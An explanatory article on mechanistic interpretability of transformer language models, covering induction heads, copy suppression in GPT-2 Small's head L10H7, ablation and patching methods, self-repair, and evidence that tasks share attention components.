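# Reusable attention mechanisms in transformers: induction heads, copy suppression and the evidence that tasks share them

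## Attention heads, circuits and what "reusable" can mean

Induction heads and copy-suppression heads are small components of transformer language models, the neural networks behind current chatbots. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the probability of whatever came after it. A copy-suppression head lowers the probability of a word that the model is about to repeat. Each seems to do one simple job wherever that job comes up, so a model's many abilities may share components.

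Work on these components belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal mechanisms of neural networks relate to their behaviour. Developers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, which researchers have to work out afterwards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists work on induction heads among the early studies that extended the approach from image models to language models.

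### From tokens to logits

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), then updates these vectors layer by layer. Each layer has attention heads, which move information from earlier token positions to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for much of this work, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all. Llama 2 70B, a larger model from Meta, has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120.

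No component overwrites what another has produced. Each one reads from a running vector at its position, the residual stream, and adds its own output to it:

stream after a layer = stream before it + outputs of the heads + output of the MLP block

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever a layer writes there stays until a later layer deletes it. After the last layer, the model rescales the final vector (layer normalisation) and multiplies it by a matrix to get one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

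Because the stream is a sum, a logit is also a sum, apart from the rescaling, so we can say that one head added 0.5 to the logit of "Mary". Researchers call this contribution the head's direct effect. A head can also act indirectly, by writing something into the stream that a later head or MLP block uses.

Elhage and colleagues further showed that the weights of a head split into two parts with separate functions. The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") determines where the head attends, meaning which earlier positions it takes information from. The OV circuit ("output" and "value") determines what the head writes once it attends there. In symbols, the output of a head at position i is

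Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, W_OV is the OV matrix, and Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position i gives to position j. The QK matrix enters only through these shares: for each pair of positions it produces a score, xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one.

Suppose a head's QK circuit favours positions that hold a name, and its OV circuit copies the attended token. In a sentence that mentions Mary, the head will raise the logit of "Mary". If the sign of the OV matrix were reversed, the same attention would lower that logit. The OV circuit copies any name in the same way, which makes the head a plausible candidate for reuse. An induction head combines a copying OV circuit with a QK circuit that attends to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token.

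### A test task and its score

Much of the evidence comes from one small task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Choosing the name that appears only once is enough to solve it.

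Wang and colleagues scored the model by logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences the average was 3.56, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as probable as "John", and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. This score compares only the two names. The right name's average probability was 49%, and much of the rest went to other words. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the same task. This figure is presumably lower because accuracy requires "Mary" to be more probable than every other token, not just "John".

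Wang and colleagues looked for a circuit, a subset of the model's components that is causally responsible for the behaviour, and found one with 26 attention heads.

### Removing and replacing parts

Experimenters test whether a component matters by interfering with it while the model runs. The crudest method is zero ablation, which sets the component's output to zero. If zeroing one head's output on the Mary sentence lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 2, the head contributed to the answer. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the head's usual output as a baseline. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

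They used mean ablation instead, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Their reference set kept the sentence templates but used three unrelated names, so that no name was the right answer. The average therefore preserves the information that a name belongs here, but not which name it is. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that this kind of ablation deletes only the information that varies across the reference set. The choice of reference set therefore determines what the experiment tests.

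Patching replaces a component's output with its output on another specific prompt. An experimenter might run the model on "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to", save the output of one head, and insert it while the model processes the Mary sentence. If Mary's lead over John shrinks, the head carried information about the names. Wang and colleagues also developed path patching, which limits the replacement to chosen routes, such as the one from a head straight to the logits. This separates direct effects from indirect ones.

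Ordinary ablations can make a component look more important than it is. The replacement value can do damage of its own, because later components process it as if it were real information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls this "spoofing" and proposes substituting whichever constant value gives the model the lowest loss (its prediction error). If a random replacement raises the loss more than this constant does, the excess is due to spoofing and not to the missing information. This remedy is incomplete, since every possible constant may carry some misleading signal.

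Self-repair can make heads seem less important than they are when they are removed. When Wang and colleagues removed the three heads that copy the right name to the output in the IOI task, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight other heads took over the copying. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the 141 other heads of GPT-2 Small by how much damage removing each one alone does. This ranking separates the eight backups from the rest only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking the heads by how much their importance grows once the three main heads are removed raises the score to 0.94.

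Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so would favor models with backup components. Dropout cannot be the whole explanation, because when McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model trained without it, a later attention layer still partly compensated.

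Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this self-repair for single heads on ordinary text. In their example, if a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. Across several families of models, they found that repair was incomplete and varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss, and the prediction improved. Repair doesn't always involve a backup component. Removing a head tends to shrink the residual stream, and layer normalisation then scales up everything that remains, which Rushing and Nanda think may account for about 30% of the effect. In the IOI case, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the repair to two heads that normally lower the answer's logit, and lower it less when the prediction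 they are suppressing is weaker.

A small drop after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) adds that a single deletion cannot distinguish a component that switches on only when another is removed from one that always responds in proportion to its input.

### Two measures of in-context learning

In-context learning means improving at a task from material in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Researchers have measured it in two different ways that sound similar.

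The more common measure is few-shot accuracy. A prompt might contain ten English words, each followed by its French translation, and then an eleventh word without one. The score is the share of such prompts that the model completes correctly.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses a broader measure. Later tokens in a text are easier to predict because the model has more to go on, so the paper subtracts the loss at the 50th token from the loss at the 500th, averaged over many texts. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) reverses the subtraction, so that a higher number means more in-context learning, and proposes the name token-loss difference. If a model's loss is 3.2 at the 50th token and 2.7 at the 500th, the token-loss difference is 0.5.

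The broad measure of in-context learning does not depend on a choice of tasks but, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge, it does not isolate any particular behaviour. A name that recurs in a story lowers the loss, just as a demonstrated task does. When Yin and Steinhardt removed heads from 12 models, the heads that mattered for one measure were mostly not the ones that mattered for the other. A finding that some mechanism "drives in-context learning" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure the researchers used.

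### Answers in the prompt and answers from memory

Tasks also differ in where the answer comes from. In an extractive task, the answer is in the prompt. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, give examples such as choosing the first item of a list or finding the one fruit in a list of animals. In an abstractive task, the model has to supply an answer that is not in the prompt, such as the capital of a named country or the opposite of a given word. The distinction depends on exact tokens, so *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) counts turning "silver" into "Silver" as abstractive.

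The distinction matters here because attention heads move information, and an extractive task only requires moving an answer that is already in the input. In the same paper's experiments, removing MLP blocks harmed performance on an abstractive task, but performance on an extractive task held up even after a large proportion of them were removed. However, IOI is extractive, and Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small could no longer do it once they removed every MLP block after the first. Even so, a shared set of attention heads is likely to explain more of an extractive task than of an abstractive one.

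### Four claims about reuse

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) describes a weakness of circuit research. In the most pessimistic case, a model handles every task in its own way, and a list of the circuits for all its tasks would be as long and unwieldy as the model itself. The list gets shorter if circuits share parts. But "reusable" can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is not evidence for the others.

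The weakest claim of reuse is that a component serves many inputs of one task. Wang and colleagues built their IOI sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, so their circuit is at least this general. But when they inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%, as one would expect of a mechanism that works by detecting the repeated name. This kind of generality doesn't rule out the pessimistic case, in which each task has its own circuit.

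A stronger claim is that related tasks share components. Merullo and colleagues compared IOI with Colored Objects, a task in which the model reads a list of objects and has to give the colour of one of them. In GPT-2 Medium, 78% of the most important heads were common to both. Although the tasks look different, both require the model to select one word from several in the prompt, so we can't infer from the overlap whether another type of task would use the same heads.

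Reuse across unrelated tasks would shorten the list the most. Induction heads are the natural candidates because, as Olsson and colleagues point out, their rule applies to any tokens. But unrelated tasks don't always share components. Merullo and colleagues note that the circuit other researchers found for a "greater than" task, which concerns the size of numbers, has essentially no overlap with the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small. Tasks can also share a component but use it differently. In the IOI circuit, the output of induction heads mainly marks the position of the repeated name instead of copying the next token.

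Finally, a mechanism may recur in other models. Different models have different weights, so they can share a type of component that does the same job, but not the same head. Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads using 34 transformers, and Merullo and colleagues reproduced the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium, with some differences in detail. But a type of head can be present in every model and matter more in some than in others. In the smallest model that Yin and Steinhardt tested, with 70 million parameters, induction heads mattered about as much for few-shot accuracy as function vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads that were not also function vector heads did about as little harm as removing heads at random.

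## How an induction circuit finds and copies a token

After the sequence "a b c a", an induction head should attend to "b", because "b" followed the earlier "a". The vector at "b" must contain information about the token before it, because an attention score depends only on the vectors at two positions, the one that attends and the one it attends to. A previous-token head in an earlier layer adds this information by writing into each position which token came just before. The induction head can then attend to the position whose preceding token matches the current one.

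### What a single attention layer can do

Elhage and colleagues began with models that have one attention layer and no MLP blocks. When the heads of such a model read the residual stream, it holds only the tokens' embeddings, the vectors that stand for them. Leaving position aside, everything a head does then follows from two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

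attention table = W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E

output table = W_U W_OV W_E

Here W_E turns tokens into embeddings and W_U turns the final vector into logits. The attention table gives the score between the current token and any earlier token. The output table shows how attending to a token changes the logit of every possible next token.

Together the tables store three-token patterns, which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. If "keep" appears earlier in the text and the current token is "in", a head might raise the logit of "mind". The format is crude because the output table does not depend on the current token. A head that raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at" must therefore also raise "bay" after "keep … in".

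Most heads in these models copy. By Elhage and colleagues' measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model did so, attending to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and raising their logits. Some of this copying looks like induction, but it is possible only because training has stored associations between particular tokens. For example, many vocabularies have a single token for "Ralph" with a space before it but split the name into "R" and "alph" without one. At "R", some heads attend to an earlier "Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

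Induction has to work without stored associations, and a single layer cannot do this in the same way. After "a b c a" induction predicts "b", and after "a c b a" it predicts "c". Both sequences have the same tokens before the final "a", so a single layer with no information about position computes the same scores and gives the same output for both. With position information, a head could favour the second token, but it would fail on "c a b a", where the answer is the third token. As Olsson and colleagues point out, the score for "b" can depend on the token before "b" only if an earlier head has moved that information.

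They also built a model in which the limit does not apply. A head computes its score from a query vector at the current position and a key vector at the earlier one, and they changed the key at position j to a mixture of two keys:

new kⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

The model learns α, and σ maps it to a share between 0 and 1. Each key can now carry information about the preceding token, so one layer is enough for induction. One-layer models with this change showed the sudden improvement during training that accompanies induction heads in deeper models, but ordinary one-layer models did not.

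### How two heads combine

In an unmodified transformer, the later head has to read what the earlier head wrote into the residual stream, which Elhage and colleagues call composition. The earlier head's output can change where the later head attends by altering its queries (Q-composition) or keys (K-composition). It can also change the information the later head moves by altering its values (V-composition). The induction heads in Elhage and colleagues' small models rely on K-composition.

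The algebra is short. Let tⱼ be the token at position j, written as a vector with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else, and let P be the OV matrix of a perfect previous-token head. If we ignore the other heads, the residual stream at position j after the first layer is

xⱼ = W_E tⱼ + P W_E tⱼ₋₁

Substituting this into the induction head's attention score, xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, gives a sum of several terms, and one of them compares the current token with the token before position j:

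tᵢᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK P W_E) tⱼ₋₁

The product in brackets is again a table with a row and a column for every token. If its diagonal entries are large and the rest are small, the score is high exactly when the current token matches the token before position j. The induction head also needs an output table with a large diagonal, so that attending to a token raises that token's logit. The token at position j determines what the head copies but doesn't affect the matching.

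Some models produce the same behaviour through a different mechanism. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that in GPT-2 an earlier head attends from the current token to its previous occurrence and copies the position of that occurrence to the current token. The induction head then uses Q-composition to shift the position forward by one and attends to the token there. This works only if the residual stream contains position information, as it does in GPT-2 but not in the models that Olsson and colleagues trained. Two heads that behave alike on a test may therefore belong to different circuits.

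### A worked example

Take a vocabulary of four tokens, a, b, c and d, and the sequence "a b c a". Suppose the previous-token head is perfect, the matching table has 4 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and the output table has 5 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Suppose also that nothing else in the model affects the logits, so each token would have a probability of 25% without the induction head.

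At the final "a", the head compares "a" with the token before each position:

| Position | Token | Token before it | Score | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | none | 0 | 0.017 |
| 2 | b | a | 4 | 0.948 |
| 3 | c | b | 0 | 0.017 |
| 4 | a | c | 0 | 0.017 |

Softmax produces the last column by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Since e⁴ is about 54.6 and e⁰ is 1, position 2 gets 54.6 / (54.6 + 3) = 0.948, and each of the others gets 1 / 57.6 = 0.017.

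The head then adds to each token's logit 5 times the attention that the token received:

- b: 5 × 0.948 = 4.74
- a: 5 × (0.017 + 0.017) = 0.17, since "a" occupies two positions
- c: 5 × 0.017 = 0.09
- d: 0

A second softmax turns these logits into probabilities. The exponentials are about 114.4 for "b", 1.19 for "a", 1.09 for "c" and 1 for "d", which add up to 117.7. The probability of "b" is 114.4 / 117.7, or about 97%.

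The calculation does not depend on the particular tokens, so in "d c b d" the same head would give "c" the same 97%. If the current token has appeared twice before with different successors, as in "a b a c a", the head gives each successor about 49% of its attention.

A score of 4 is enough here only because the sequence is so short. With one match among n positions, a matching position with score s gets a share eˢ / (eˢ + n − 1) of the attention. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a score of 4 would give it only 5%, and the head would need a score of about 10 to get back to 96%. If the current token had not appeared before, the head in this example would spread its attention evenly. The heads that Elhage and colleagues studied instead attend to a special token at the start of the text and add almost nothing to the prediction.

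### Reading the tables in trained models

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarised the tables by their eigenvalues. In an output table, a positive eigenvalue corresponds to a combination of tokens that raises its own logits. A table that copies should therefore have mostly positive eigenvalues, as should a table that matches identical tokens. A random table has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. In their two-layer model, all the induction heads were at the extreme positive end for both tables.

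The test is not circular, even though they had picked out these heads partly because the heads read strongly from the previous-token head. A strong connection could just as well have had negative eigenvalues. The eigenvalue summary can still mislead, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can lower the logits of some of the tokens it appears to copy.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer, with one head per layer and no MLP blocks, on lists of items and labels. Given "cat 3, dog 7, owl 2, dog", the model should predict 7. There were only 32 tokens and 32 positions, so they could display all the relevant matrix entries instead of summarizing them. The large entries in the first layer made each position attend to the one before it. Those in the second layer matched the current token against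 what the first head had retrieved, and the output matrix converted the result into a prediction. Apart from some noise, the model contained nothing else.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how closely heads in two-layer models trained on real text follow the rule, and reported the results in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. He replaced each head's attention with an idealised pattern and measured how much of the head's benefit to the loss survived. For the previous-token head, attending only to the preceding token preserved 99% of the benefit. For the induction head, attending to exact matches, or to the first token when there was no match, preserved about 65%. Adding matches on two consecutive tokens raised this to about 75%, so about a quarter of the induction head's benefit came from attention that these rules do not describe.

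### The repeated-random-token test

In larger models researchers usually look for induction heads by their behaviour. They generate K random tokens, repeat the sequence, and check whether each token in the second copy attends to the token that followed it in the first. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, give the formula for this prefix-matching score, where A(i, j) is the share of attention that position i gives to position j:

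prefix-matching score = (1/K) × Σ A(K + t, t + 1), summed over t = 1, …, K

For the head in the worked example and the sequence "a b c a b c", K is 3 and the relevant shares are A(4, 2) = 0.948, A(5, 3) = 0.932 and A(6, 4) = 0.916. The score is their average, 0.93. An untrained head, which spreads its attention almost evenly over the earlier positions, scores about (ln 2)/K.

Details of the test vary. Olsson and colleagues repeated 25 random tokens four times and averaged over ten such sequences. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, used 16 sequences of 128 random tokens, each repeated once. Their untrained model scored about 0.006, close to the approximation's 0.005. They counted a head as an induction head if it scored above 0.3. Any such threshold is a convention, since Olsson and colleagues found a continuum of scores, although some heads were far above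 chance.

The tokens are random because, in ordinary text, a head that attends to any plausible next word will often attend to the word that followed last time, and would be mistaken for an induction head. Random tokens have no plausible successors, so a high score has to come from the repetition.

The score measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues tested copying separately, by measuring how far a head raises the logit of the token it attends to. One head in their 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85 for prefix matching and only 0.20 for copying, on a scale from −1 to 1. A head can also attend to a position but move very little from it, so Elhage and colleagues weighted their attention diagrams by the size of the vector being moved.

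A high score also does not show that a head matters on real text. Few texts consist of a random sequence and its repetition, and other components may make the same prediction anyway. The induction heads that Yin and Steinhardt removed from larger models pass this kind of test, yet removing them did little harm.

### Toy models of how the circuit forms

An induction head is of little use without a previous-token head, whose output goes unused until there is an induction head to read it, so it is not obvious how training produces the pair. Muşat and colleagues explained how this happens for their task of items and labels, using a simplified transformer that keeps each head's output in a separate part of the residual stream. If its vectors have length D, the model has 28D² weights, or 114,688 for D = 64.

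They proved that training changes these weights along only 19 independent directions, however large the model or the task. The proof uses symmetry. If rotating all the item vectors together leaves the training data statistically unchanged, it must also leave the average gradient unchanged. Each block of the weight matrices must therefore take a simple form that a few numbers describe. The theorem assumes that all weights start at zero and that every training step averages over the entire data distribution. Ordinary training, which meets neither condition exactly, still produced weights with the predicted structure.

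Only three of the 19 numbers became large in the experiments. They set how strongly each label attends to the item before it, how strongly the query attends to a label whose item matches, and how strongly the model outputs the label it has retrieved. Together, these steps make an induction circuit. When Muşat and colleagues let only these three numbers change, the circuit formed in much the same way and slightly sooner.

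In this reduced model they also proved how long formation takes. For a list of N pairs, the time grows in proportion to N² once N is large, so doubling the length of the list makes the wait about four times as long. The steps occur in a fixed order:

1. **Output.** Before the heads have learned anything, the second one returns an average of everything in the list. The correct label is part of that average, so passing it on reduces the error a little. This step takes time proportional to N.
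2. **Matching.** The untrained first head also averages over earlier positions, so each label's position already holds a faint trace of its item. That gives the second head something to match, but the signal is so weak that this step takes time proportional to N².
3. **Attention to the previous item.** With the other two in place, a sharper first head immediately improves the predictions, and it forms quickly.

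So the pair can form because the untrained first head already does a weak version of its job. These results depend on further assumptions, including that the vectors for different items and labels are at right angles to each other. Other work supports parts of this account. Singh, Moskovitz and Hill (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, held chosen activations fixed throughout training on synthetic data and identified three interacting subcircuits that drive formation. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that a simple equation in context size and batch size predicts when induction heads form in real language models, regardless of model size. Context size therefore matters outside the toy setting too. Batch size has no counterpart in Muşat and colleagues' theory, because they assume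 that each step uses all the data. Aoyama and colleagues also found that formation depends strongly on how often and how reliably pairs of adjacent tokens recur in the training data.

Gonon and colleagues designed a task that a model can hardly solve without matching and copying. Each context is a series of random vectors drawn from the same Gaussian distribution. The final vector, the query, is correlated with one earlier vector at a random position, and the model has to output a fixed transformation of the vector that follows this match. The vectors are new each time, so the model cannot memorise pairs, and the matching vector differs from the others only in its correlation with the query.

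Transformers with 2 to 32 layers learned the task, and every one that succeeded had both previous-token heads and induction heads. In the two-layer models, the previous-token heads formed in the first layer and the induction heads in the second, as the loss dropped sharply. Single-layer models never solved the task, as the argument from the weights predicts, although some of their heads partly developed one pattern or the other. Recurrent networks and other architectures without attention did much worse than transformers of the same size, even with 30 times as many training steps.

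They then tested whether the circuit was specific to Gaussian vectors. They froze a trained model's internal layers and trained only new input and output layers on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. The model saw two characters with arbitrary labels and had to give the label of whichever one appeared again. It reached 90% accuracy with at most a third of the computation that a model trained from scratch needed, so the frozen layers were evidently useful for matching images too.

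Gonon and colleagues also proved a result about how attention becomes sharp in a minimal model with a perfect, fixed previous-token head. If training drives the error to zero and certain technical conditions hold, the matching weights keep growing. The gap between the true match's score and the other scores widens, and the attention on the match approaches 1. The head in the worked example would need this growth in scores for longer texts. The theorem does not guarantee that training will drive the error to zero.

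### Induction circuits in models with MLP blocks

Reading the weights of small models shows that two attention heads are enough for induction. It also supports the main reason for expecting reuse, which is that the rule applies to any tokens. But most of these models had no MLP blocks, which hold about two-thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer and produce output that many attention heads use. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues could not yet reverse-engineer an induction head in any model with MLP blocks, which is partly why they defined induction heads by their behaviour.

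Fittschen and colleagues have since made more progress with a 12-layer model of 127 million parameters. They trained it on English text, replaced its tokenizer and its input and output layers, and trained it again on different English text. It learned faster than a model that started from random weights. To test whether an induction circuit was responsible, they wrote one by hand into a randomly initialised model, using a few statistics measured on the trained model but none of its weights. After 30 million words of training, the model with the handmade circuit had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the previously trained model and 88.4 for the model with only random starting weights. Researchers' description of the circuit is therefore complete enough to build one that helps on real text, at least early in training. The advantage from earlier training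 faded as the randomly initialised model formed its own circuit.

The two-head description leaves out the first MLP block, which the same experiments showed that both heads depend on. When Fittschen and colleagues zeroed the block's output, the attention of the main previous-token head to the preceding token fell from 0.99 to 0.03, and the prefix-matching score of an induction head four layers later fell from 0.70 to 0.03. When they replaced the output with its average instead, both heads worked as before, at 1.00 and 0.80, so they needed only a constant vector from the block. A previous-token head has to attend by distance whatever the tokens are, and a signal that is the same at every position makes this possible. Copying recovered only partly, with a loss of 6.2 in the intact model, 11.5 with the block zeroed and 7.8 with the constant, so the block also contributes something that varies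 with the text.

Induction heads in much larger models are harder to explain when the match is looser than an exact repetition. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the same circuit may compare and copy more abstract features, which earlier layers have written into the residual stream. The tables in this section cannot confirm that, because they map tokens directly to scores and logits. When MLP blocks transform the vectors in between, the tables describe only one of the routes by which a token can affect the head.

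## Copy suppression, measured in one head over ordinary text

Researchers usually study a head on prompts written for one task, which doesn't show what the head does on other text. In *Copy Suppression*, Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and colleagues instead tried to explain the behaviour of one GPT-2 Small head across ordinary web text. The head, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7, counting both from zero), is a negative head, meaning that it mainly lowers the model's confidence in particular tokens.

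### The three steps

When GPT-2 Small reads "All's fair in love and" with L10H7 removed, it continues with "love". The intact head prevents this in three steps:

1. Components in earlier layers predict a token that is already in the context, here "love".
2. L10H7 attends from the current position back to the earlier "love".
3. It writes a vector into the residual stream that lowers the logit of "love".

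Suppose the earlier layers give "love" a logit of 5.0 and "war" a logit of 4.5, which makes "love" about 1.6 times as probable as "war". Suppose also that L10H7 gives 60% of its attention to the earlier "love", and that its OV circuit lowers an attended token's logit by 2 at full attention. The logit of "love" then falls by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, to 3.8. The logit of "war" stays at 4.5, so "war" is now about twice as probable as "love".

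An induction head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. L10H7 instead attends to earlier occurrences of the token that the model is about to predict, so the current token ("and") matters only through its influence on that prediction.

To see how often this happens, McDougall and colleagues used the logit lens, which estimates what the model would predict at an intermediate layer by converting the residual stream there into logits as if it were the final one. They sampled from the 5% of predictions on which L10H7 had the largest effect, which accounted for half of the head's reduction in loss. All three steps were visible in 80% of the sample: one of the ten most strongly predicted tokens was already in the context, it was among the two tokens that L10H7 attended to most, and it was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. For example, after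 "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the head lowered the logit for a second "Adobe", which made the correct word, "passwords", more likely.

### Evidence from the weights

The output table introduced by Elhage and colleagues shows how attending to any given token changes the logit of every token. For L10H7, McDougall and colleagues built the table from each token's vector after the first MLP block instead of from its raw embedding. GPT-2 Small's performance barely depends on the raw embedding after that block. Deleting the embedding from the residual stream there even lowered the loss slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

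L10H7 has strongly negative entries on the diagonal of this table, where a head that copies has large positive ones. For 84.70% of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of", "that" and "the". An earlier appearance of one of these words does little to predict another, so there is less copying to suppress.

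The table describes an idealised case in which the head attends to one token and that token's position holds no other information. The result on real text was similar. When L10H7 gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases. In 42% of cases the attended token was in the top ten but was not the most suppressed, and in nine out of ten of these the most suppressed token was a variant of it, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". McDougall and colleagues therefore suggest that the head suppresses a word together with its variants.

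The test of the QK circuit used a token's unembedding vector as the query, to represent a prediction of that token. This vector is the direction in the residual stream that raises the token's logit. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the highest attention score went to the token's own key.

A head that simply matched identical tokens might also produce that result, because GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to turn the final vector into logits. McDougall and colleagues tested this possibility by using the current token's vector as the query instead. The match was much weaker, so the head responds mainly to the model's predictions rather than to the current token.

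### How much of the head's effect this explains

The weights show what L10H7 can do, but it might do other things as well. McDougall and colleagues therefore deleted everything except copy suppression and measured how closely the model's predictions stayed the same. At each position they made two changes:

- **Attention.** They kept the head's contributions only from the 5% of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the rest with averages.
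- **Output.** From each contribution they kept only the part along the attended token's own unembedding vector, and only if it lowered that token's logit.

They compared predictions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If the intact model gives token i a probability pᵢ and the altered model gives it qᵢ, then

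KL = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

They averaged this over many predictions, once for the model with only copy suppression left in the head, and once for a baseline in which they mean-ablated the head's direct effect on the logits. The score is

effect explained = 1 − (average KL with only copy suppression kept) / (average KL with the direct effect removed)

Copy suppression scored 76.9%. A score of 77% would result, for example, if removing the direct effect gave an average KL of 0.0100 and keeping only copy suppression gave 0.0023. Restricting only the attention preserved 95.2% of the effect and restricting only the output preserved 81.1%, so most of the loss came from restricting the output. On the 1% of predictions where removing the head mattered most, copy suppression explained 88.1% of the effect.

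The figure can make an explanation look more complete than it is. For small changes, KL divergence grows with roughly the square of the change in logits, so an explanation that misses half of every logit change would still score about 75%. The result also depends on the measure. Copy suppression recovered 82% when McDougall and colleagues used the head's average effect on the loss, but only 45% when they used the size of the change in loss on each prediction, whether good or bad. L10H7 helps on average but makes nearly as many predictions worse as it makes better, and the three-step description fits worst where the head isn't much use. It is also unclear what a poor description would score, since many other late heads scored above 50% under these restrictions, though none scored as high as L10H7.

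The experiment also takes the size of each contribution it keeps from the head's attention in the intact model. The description therefore covers which tokens the head suppresses, but not exactly when it will act or how strongly.

To measure that gap, McDougall and colleagues recomputed the head's attention to each token using only the part of the query that represents a prediction of that token, which is the component along the token's unembedding vector. This recovered 25% of the effect, or 61% when they allowed for variants of a word and fitted two correction factors for every token in the vocabulary. In most of the worst remaining failures, the head was attending to a capitalised word, which suggests that it was still suppressing copies but that the recomputed attention had missed them. The head's attention therefore depends on something besides the prediction, which they did not identify.

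### Negative name movers and anti-induction heads

Researchers had already found negative heads on two narrow tasks and named them differently. In the IOI task, Wang and colleagues found heads that made "Mary", the right answer, less likely, and called them negative name movers. Olsson and colleagues found heads that attend as induction heads do but have the opposite effect. When "Barack" appears again after "Barack Obama", such a head attends to "Obama" and makes it less likely as the next word. McDougall and colleagues call these anti-induction heads.

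Copy suppression explains why training would produce a head that works against the correct answer in both tasks. The head needs no knowledge of either task, because it only lowers predictions of tokens that are already in the context. In the IOI sentence, name mover heads predict "Mary", which appeared earlier, so the negative head lowers that prediction. In the repeated sequence, induction heads predict "Obama", and the negative head lowers that too. The negative heads don't lower "Mary" enough to change GPT-2 Small's answer, and on ordinary text copy suppression helps more than it hurts.

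If this is right, heads that suppress names in sentences should also suppress repeated tokens in random sequences, though the two tasks have little in common on the surface. McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several models on both tasks and found a strong correlation among heads with positive scores on both. L10H7 had the highest score in GPT-2 Small on each task. But the correlation doesn't establish that every head in the comparison follows the three steps.

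An experiment on GPT-2 Small also provides causal evidence. L10H7 and a second negative head, L11H10, normally attend more to "Mary" than to "John". McDougall and colleagues replaced what these heads receive from the name movers with values from sentences about other people. The difference in attention nearly vanished, falling to 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10. The name movers' output therefore causes the negative heads to attend to "Mary", as the second step requires.

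### Suppression as a source of self-repair

A head that suppresses copying has a smaller effect when there is less copying to suppress. Suppose the name movers add 3 to the logit of "Mary" and the negative heads respond by subtracting 1, for a net gain of 2. Removing the name movers also removes the suppression, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 3, and the name movers look a third less important than they are.

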